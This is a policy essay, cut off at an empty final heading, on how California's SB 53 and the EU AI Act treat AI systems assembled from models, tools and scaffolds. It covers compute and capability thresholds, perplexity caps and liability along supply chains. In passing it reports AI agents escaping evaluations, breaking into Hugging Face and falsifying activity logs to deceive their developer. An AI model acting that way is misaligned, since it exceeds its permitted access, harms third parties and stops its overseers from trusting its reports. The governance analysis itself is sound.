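SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a frontier model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

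No account of the attack reports an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident might have qualified under the law only as deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that suggests and may not cover the falsified activity logs. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and falsifying logs is arguably a different behaviour. OpenAI could still argue that the falsified logs did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

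State officials decided that it did not. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reports. He could have meant the severity of the incident or the size of the models. A spokesperson for the same office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests that Snow meant severity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, which could also refer to either.

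OpenAI's proposed amendment also suggests that the size of the models was not the main obstacle. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another company's security. Neither The Next Web nor *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions any request to change the compute threshold.

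Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has given a different explanation, saying that a California review blamed the compute threshold. He probably means *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published in November. It followed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble refers to agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. The review's main recommendations, as summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are state-set standards with independent testing, wider incident reporting with emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They do not include a lower compute threshold, although standards for all AI companies would presumably apply below the present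 one.

Both explanations can be true, because a developer must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model and is of a listed kind. If OpenAI's models were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, no report was due, however severe the attack. The published accounts of the attack do not give the models' training compute, so the compute threshold may have been enough by itself to rule out a report. On the state's reading, however, the event was not of a listed kind, so no report was due regardless of compute, and lowering the threshold would have changed nothing unless legislators had also widened the list of incidents.

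### 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

The stronger argument for a lower threshold comes from the models now on the market. In December 2026 McCandlish stated that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators chose that threshold to single out the frontier, but it excluded most of that year's models from one of the leading developers. One model above the threshold would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But SB 53's incident categories refer to frontier models, so if a Claude model below the threshold escaped from a test, the company would have no duty to report it, however serious the consequences.

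Anthropic (2026) had proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* that June. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. In the three sums above, the framework would cover Alder and Birch separately if each met the revenue or spending test, since 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training alone exceeds the compute threshold. It would also cover the company with five models of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if each model used 9 × 10²⁴.

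David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would hurt smaller firms. A rough cost estimate supports his concern. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, while 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million. A compute test alone would cover many more companies at the lower threshold.

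Anthropic's revenue and spending tests largely answer this objection. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run is very unlikely to have $500 million in revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. Compliance costs could still matter to companies just above those limits. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed amendments could create a regulatory "moat" around established firms, because smaller developers would have to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology.

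The size tests have a drawback too, because they exempt a small company's model even if it is as dangerous as a large company's. This is most troubling when the small company publishes its weights, since a rich downstream developer could then build on several such models, none of which had ever faced a mandatory test. A company's revenue and spending help show whether it can afford to comply, but they are poor measures of what its model can do in combination with others.

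The measured gains from tools and scaffolds are a separate reason to prefer a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose legislators are worried about anything that performs like a bare model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If tools and scaffolds commonly improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the threshold for the model alone should be 10²⁶ ÷ 5, or 2 × 10²⁵. If the gain is twentyfold, it should be 5 × 10²⁴. The estimates are too rough to set an exact number, but they suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ leaves no margin for the tools and scaffolds that almost every serious user will add.

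### Compute as a first filter

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The following year, experts he had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the experts found static compute thresholds both too narrow and too broad, as Wang and colleagues did, and argued that a model's capabilities, access and use should matter more than its size.

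These criticisms are strong if compute decides everything, but weaker if it only decides which models somebody must look at more closely. Compute suits that narrower job under California's own criteria for reviewing its definitions. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know as early as possible whether the law covers them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists. Chip purchases and cloud bills also give outsiders something to check.

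Training compute also tracks one important part of the danger, because a system's strongest model often limits what it can do, and developers have generally made models stronger by using more compute. A compute threshold will therefore cover many of the components that matter most. It will work less well as training becomes more efficient, so it needs regular revision.

It is worse for a first filter to miss a dangerous model than to select a harmless one, because a missed model won't be caught at any later stage, whereas selecting a harmless one only leads to some unnecessary testing. That favours a low threshold with light initial duties, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, and heavier duties only for models whose results cause concern. SB 53 partly follows this structure by giving lighter duties to developers below a revenue limit, but it assigns the heavier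 duties by revenue rather than test results.

California's threshold is also slow to change. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions. The final law instead requires an annual report of recommendations, which only the legislature can enact. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can designate individual models in the meantime.

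Even a low, frequently revised training-compute threshold gives no one a reason to reassess a model that has already been screened when an outside party adds tools to it, because the tools do not change the amount of compute used to train the model.

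## Capability thresholds and the choice of what to test

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model or system can do. Adding a tool to a model can change its test scores but not its training compute. A capability threshold can therefore catch a dangerous combination of harmless components, but only if somebody decides to test that combination.

These thresholds already have some legal force. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a framework that sets out their thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both provisions alongside the policies of AI companies. Each developer writes its own thresholds, so it also has considerable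 influence over what to test.

### From a dangerous task to a decision

Testers begin by defining a dangerous task precisely enough to measure it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the EU Code, defines a hacking tier that a model reaches if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Other tests measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

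The testers then choose a configuration: which version of the model to use, with which tools and scaffold, how much inference compute to allow, and whether to leave the safety filters on. After that, they can start elicitation, the effort to get the best performance out of that configuration. Even experienced teams fall short at elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts), though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models (Anthropic, 2026).

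Testers compare a model's test results with the capability threshold and leave a safety margin, because the tests may understate what the model can do and its capability may grow before the next test. Nobody has a reliable way to size this margin. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, but the company later said it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques.

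In the hypothetical example from the opening section, the limit was a 50% success rate. Suppose the testers add a safety margin and act at 25%. The general-purpose model scores 5% alone and, say, 22% with a code interpreter, so it stays below 25% both times. With the interpreter and the specialised scientific model together, it scores 60%. Better elicitation of the model alone would not have revealed this, and neither would a reasonable safety margin, because the missing capability was in the other components.

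### What developers include

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the plainest answer about which configuration to test. The company evaluates a model as part of a system, with the scaffolding and tools available for the planned deployment. It typically tests a version without safety mitigations, which also covers the risk that someone later removes a filter. This works well when Meta runs the finished product itself. If Meta publishes the weights instead, the "available" tools should include everything the public can download, but the framework does not make this explicit.

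One of OpenAI's thresholds depends on what a model can do when combined with other tools. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "Critical" level for biology if it can be connected to tools and equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Testing only the model's text answers could not establish whether it meets this threshold. A model reaches the lower "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

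Google DeepMind's thresholds apply to "models or systems", but the company derives them from the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. Read literally, this approach could miss a model that is dangerous only when combined with other tools. For example, if an attack requires planning and exact calculation, a model with a code interpreter needs to be able to do only the planning. DeepMind's testers may well allow for this, since METR counts the company among the seven, out of twelve, whose policies include a commitment to elicit full capability.

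Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, because nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations should be decisive. Such an argument can address any combination of components, but an outsider cannot tell beforehand which combinations it has to cover.

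The same policy states its thresholds for "AI systems". One threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Whether a model meets this threshold depends on where it is used, so the same model could meet it when helping to train its successor at an AI company but not when used in a shop.

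Under METR's draft for the EU Code, developers consider a model's "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. These include tool use, parallel computing and interactions with other AI systems, so the draft covers most of what matters when one company runs many copies of its own model. METR cautions that the draft may not comply fully with the Code.

### Choosing among a million sets

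Twenty components form 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets. At one test a day, a laboratory would need almost 2,900 years to test them all. There are only 190 pairs, but testing them alone would miss the dangerous set in the example above, which has three members.

Testers can take a shortcut if adding a component never removes a capability, as in Spera's model. The full set of twenty components is then at least as capable as any smaller set, so if it stays below the limit, a single test clears all 1,048,575 combinations. If it exceeds the limit, the testers can remove one component at a time, putting it back only if the remaining set no longer exceeds the limit. After at most twenty more tests, they will have a dangerous set that needs all of its components to exceed the limit, although there may be other such sets.

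Adding components to a real system can lower its score, because some components may be filters and a model offered twenty tools may choose badly among them. Switching off the filters before testing solves part of the problem, and if only one test is possible, it is still better to test a large assembly than the bare model. But a low score for the full set is only evidence, not proof, that smaller sets would also score low.

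In practice, developers narrow the choice of what to test by asking how people will use the model. Meta starts from the planned deployment. Companies also start from threat models, which are accounts of how somebody could cause a catastrophe. METR finds that the most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For each, testers can work out what a plausible attacker would assemble and then build it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, recommend something similar and give the example of a complete hacking operation that scans social media, writes a deceptive email, takes over an account, steals information and hides the traces.

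Starting from the attacker seems the better rule for catastrophic risks, because attackers are not confined to the tools that a developer supplies. This approach will still miss combinations that nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it also gives developers a reason not to look too hard, because a company that builds the strongest possible attack system around its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to release the model knowingly. They conclude that outside groups should lead this kind of testing, though they warn that outsiders can also be biased.

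### Why results expire

A test result describes one configuration on one date. Adding a twenty-first component raises the number of possible sets to 2,097,151, and even a laboratory that had tested every earlier set would have tested slightly less than half of them. Most of the sets that include the new component will be harmless, but earlier test results cannot show which ones are harmful.

OpenAI found that its o1-preview model could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. It later assessed deep research, a product in which a model searches the web at length and writes reports. According to METR, OpenAI judged that deep research, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The underlying models also differed, so web search does not account for the whole change, but testing o1-preview alone was no longer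 a good way to judge what OpenAI's products could do.

Test results go out of date, so developers name events that require a new test. METR's draft calls for light testing whenever effective compute doubles, after each stage of further training, and before the developer gives the model new tools. It calls for a full assessment whenever capabilities or affordances change materially. The most capable models on the market also need a full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Meta promises a new report when it releases an existing model with tools or scaffolds that materially increase the model's capabilities in a dangerous field. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover all its deployed models. METR lists OpenAI and DeepMind among nine companies that set a timetable for evaluations.

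Most of these triggers depend on what the developer does. The European Commission's guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's life if the provider carries it out or someone else does so on the provider's behalf, which excludes a scaffold built independently by a third party. Meta commits to updating a report if circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment. A powerful new public scaffold could meet that condition, but Meta would have to notice it before updating the report.

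Testing on a fixed schedule eventually catches outside changes, but frequent testing leaves less time for each evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six because rushed elicitation produced worse evaluations. A tool released the day after a test could therefore go unexamined for half a year. If the model's weights are public, even prompt retesting may be of little use, because the developer cannot recall the weights.

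Monitoring how people use a model can partly make up for stale tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. This readiness holds only if the provider cooperates and users have low or medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and methods that depend on a commercial platform become ineffective when somebody runs an open-weight model at home. Monitoring works best when one company runs the whole system, so it is least useful when strangers combine a public scaffold with a public model.

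### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection to testing models. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks the recipient to open a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model does not have access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same problem arises when someone asks a series of general questions about synthetic biology, or has a model summarise true news stories and then adds the misleading context by hand.

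They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious links already stop phishing, whoever wrote the message. The exceptions include child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it.

O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. There are good practical reasons to keep testing models. Before release, a single company controls a leading model and can examine it, add safeguards or withhold it. Scaffolds, by contrast, are easy to write, and people all over the world write them. The strongest model in a system also often limits what the system can do, so controlling that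 model can weaken many combinations at once.

The two positions are closer than they look. A capability test measures whether a model can carry out a task that the testers already know is an attack, so the model does not have to judge anyone's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to track what attackers can do with the latest models. Their argument is a stronger objection to developers' reliance on training models to refuse.

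Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2024 they cited research finding that open models added little risk in automating the search for software flaws, but the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that models can now find and exploit such flaws. Testing a model reveals much more of the danger when the model can do most of an attack itself.

Even so, the point about context applies to joint capability. A model answering a question about synthetic biology has no information about what the user has already learned from other sources. A tester similarly can't know which components other people will add later. This is a reason to test models in realistic assemblies and to keep some defences elsewhere, but not to give up on model tests.

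### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would not require choosing a configuration to test. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under their plan, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

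To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and record the probability pᵢ that it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is eᴸ. If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. Researchers take the measurement after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

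Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute because it reflects improvements from more efficient pre-training, which can make a model stronger without using more FLOP.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic, welcoming the data but objecting that perplexity does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability.

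| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure by training a model to have a worse loss without making it weaker. As an extreme case, Ivanov describes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* a model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's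 *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), relays the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, which would be a large effect for such a simple rule. The true effect might well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

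Perplexity is measured by running the model alone on a fixed text, so the score is the same whatever tools or scaffolds a user later adds. A system of five models has five perplexities, and there is no agreed way to combine them. O'Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the measure cannot predict what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets software use an online service.

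Pachocki would presumably answer that these additions mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Scaffolds do achieve little around a weak model, so a cap on pre-training might limit combinations without anyone having to measure them. But the o1 and o3 results show how far capability can rise on the same base model, and nobody has shown where gains from tools would stop.

Kaplan would supplement perplexity with a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most sensitive to joint capability because every model, tool and scaffold that a company's researchers use together contributes to the speed of their research, so nobody has to guess the right configuration in advance. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold of this kind, which the company would reach if AI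 progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. However, the measure works only inside a company that can observe its own research, and it gives no warning of what an outsider could assemble for an attack.

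## Who is responsible for an assembled AI system under current law

When an outside company adds tools to a tested model, the EU's AI Act has detailed rules on who must decide whether the combination needs a new assessment. The Act sets different duties for general-purpose models and AI systems. The heaviest duties depend on capability for models and on purpose for systems, so a combination can have dangerous capabilities and still fall outside both sets of duties.

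### One product and four companies

Suppose a start-up called Cedar builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Cedar uses the model from Alder, the invented company that trained its model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and pays another firm, Dogwood, for software that extracts dates and qualifications from CVs. It connects the two with an open-source scaffold. A retailer, Elm, buys the finished tool.

Alder is the model provider. Its model is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so Alder must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also give companies like Cedar documentation about the model. Cedar is the system provider. Its system is used for employment, one of eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk purposes (Annex III), so Cedar must manage the system's risks, check its data, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. Dogwood is a component supplier and mainly has to agree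 terms with Cedar. Elm is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and has lighter duties.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, the model and the agent. The split makes sense because each company controls different things, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it works only if the companies share information. If Cedar builds an agent on Alder's model, for example, Cedar can't manage the model's risks unless Alder tells it about the model.

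Cedar's duties also have not taken effect yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Suppose Cedar instead joins Alder's model to a second vendor's model and a set of hacking tools to build a system that breaks into computer networks (case 2 from the opening section). Annex III does not list hacking as a purpose, so the system is not high-risk under the Act, although it could do far more damage than a tool that sorts CVs. Alder and the second vendor must each consider how people might use their own model as an agent if that model is in the systemic-risk class, but nobody has a duty to measure what the two models can do together.

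### How Article 25 moves responsibility

Under Article 25, as amended in July 2026, a company further down the supply chain takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*). For example, if Elm resells Cedar's high-risk tool under its own brand, Elm becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the work differently by contract.

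A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, those changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether the modification would be substantial if the retailer only lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist, although that also changes who gets a job.

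Schnurr lists new tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that may affect compliance. Article 25 can therefore cover a new combination even when nobody retrains the model, whereas a compute threshold cannot. But this part of the article applies only to systems that were already high-risk. A provider can also reduce the number of later changes that count by describing its plans broadly in the first assessment.

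The rule on changes of purpose works well when the change is deliberate. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it much less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some personnel staff use it to compare candidates. A strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers.

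Once responsibility moves, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about a modification, and a company with thousands of customers may have no other way of finding out.

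### What suppliers must agree

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Cedar therefore needs agreements with both Alder and Dogwood. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary terms for such contracts.

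People who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the developer of Cedar's scaffold owes Cedar nothing. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so Alder would still need an agreement with Cedar even if it had published its model's weights, though it is hard to see how a publisher could negotiate with everyone who downloads a file. It is also unclear how the agreement requirement interacts with the rule on changed purposes. According to Schnurr, a supplier that forbids high-risk uses is released from the duty to cooperate with a new provider, but the Act does not similarly release it from the written agreement.

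Exempting open-source authors is reasonable, since few volunteers could support every company that uses their code. But in case 4, where strangers connect a public scaffold to public models, the scaffold's author has no duty under this article. A written agreement would not help much there anyway, because someone planning an attack would not ask for one.

### The one-third rule

A company that retrains another company's model can become a model provider as well. The Act sets no test for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original training compute. For a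 model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP,

so a company that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on further training stays below it, while one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

The limit is relative because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same text. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. This makes the limit much stricter for that modifier.

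| Original model | Limit if the modifier knows or can estimate its compute | Limit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The Commission meant the rule to apply to very few companies. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently qualify.

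Adding tools or connecting a second model uses no training compute, so a company could make any number of these additions without using its allowance. The guidelines treat a one-third increase in training compute, which multiplies the total by 1.33, as a sign of significant change. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the additions they surveyed improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 5. The comparison is rough, because further training aimed at one skill can change a model more than the same amount of general training. Even so, the rule ignores additions that are cheaper than further training and often improve a model more.

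The Commission could reply that the compute figure is only indicative and that the real test is whether a model's capabilities have changed. That might help with a company that retrains a model slightly and gets a large improvement. It would not help much with Cedar's hacking system, because connecting two models does not modify either of them.

### Several systems in one hospital

Some of the Act's difficulties appear even when every component is high-risk and has passed its assessment. In Schnurr's example, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score affects how much anaesthetic the second suggests and how readily the third raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

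The first vendor then improves its model's accuracy for elderly patients through an update it had planned in advance. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system, which nobody has changed, may miss patients it would previously have caught. Schnurr thinks it is not obvious where the modification took place, or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their products.

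According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance treats several AI systems that work together through linked actions in one high-risk use as a single high-risk system. *Boiling the Frog* infers that this could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category. That seems to go too far, because the classification applies to systems rather than models and still depends on their purpose. Under the draft, the hospital's whole arrangement would be high-risk. Its provider would be harder to identify, because no vendor sold the whole arrangement and the hospital may think of itself as a customer.

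Many small updates can also add up to a substantial change in a system. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, but warns about the extra cost. Apple, Microsoft and other members of CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, would bear some of that cost. The one-third rule may need a similar check. Read literally, it would let three unrelated companies each add 30% to a model's training in turn without any of them becoming its provider.

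### The dispute over agents

The Commission maintains that the Act already covers AI agents, though it describes its views as preliminary. Its help desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition might not capture what agents do autonomously.

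The Commission has the stronger argument about definitions, since a model with tools and a scaffold fits the ordinary meaning of an AI system. Purpose is more of a problem, because an agent with access to a company's files might start ranking job applicants as one step towards a broader goal, without anyone having decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody changed the purpose.

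In 2026 the debate turned to agents that escape from tests. After the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission holds that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

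The Act exempts research and testing before release, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". An agent that escapes a planned laboratory test and breaks into real computers fits neither description well. The Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data outside a laboratory, which does not seem to cover an accident, so a company could argue that the exemption still applies. That argument is weaker if one of the models involved was already on the EU market.

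The Commission appears to take the wider view in practice. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier escape in May. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

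Even if the Commission wins, its strongest powers apply to one model at a time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to an order by shutting down one model and using another. The replacement could use the same tools and scaffold.

On the separate question of compensating victims, the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules, partly because it is hard to assign responsibility along the chain of suppliers.

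### California's combination clauses

California's legislature has addressed combinations more directly than the EU. The legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have treated a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a "covered model derivative", and giving a model tools or data as a post-training modification. The bill would have required developers to describe, before training began, how their tests would assess the risks of such modifications. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage.

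In case 4, the publisher of a covered model would therefore have had to consider, before releasing it, the scaffolds that other people might build for it. The bill's shutdown duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled, so the publisher would not have had to recall everyone's copies, which would have been impossible.

SB 1047 limited this responsibility by excluding harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause the harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which, unlike SB 1047, became law, drops the idea of a derivative but keeps a shorter version of the exclusion. It excludes harm from a combination if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The exclusion adds little, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material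 contribution.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose a hacking program could already shut down a power grid and a frontier model only chose the best moment to do it. The model added nothing to the program's ability, so SB 1047 would have excluded the harm. Under SB 53, choosing the moment could count as a material contribution if it made the damage much worse.

Neither law defines "materially contribute", and the phrase is hardest to apply when two components are each necessary. Suppose a frontier model and a chemistry tool always fail separately but succeed in 60% of attempts together. Removing either one lowers the success rate to zero, so each seems responsible for the whole result. Negligence law has long dealt with this problem. California courts ask whether something was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and it need not be the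 only cause. Under that test, both components contributed materially, and the model's developer could not avoid responsibility by blaming the tool.

A component can't count as material just because the attack needs it, since the attack also needs an operating system and electricity. If these are excluded because any ordinary substitute would do, the developer could argue that its own model was replaceable too. For example, if an older, unregulated model would have succeeded 55% of the time with the same tool, the frontier model added only 5 percentage points.

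SB 53's wording favours measuring a model's contribution against having no model at all. The legislature excluded risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, but it wrote no similar exclusion for combinations. Even the exclusion for information does not apply if the only other source is another foundation model. A court would therefore probably find that a frontier model contributed materially if it was necessary to the harm, even if a weaker model could have done nearly as well.

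This reading prevents a developer from using a combination as an excuse, but SB 53 still places no duties on the chemistry tool's supplier or the person who joined the parts. If both components were models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the question of what "materially contribute" means would not arise.

### Options for downstream developers

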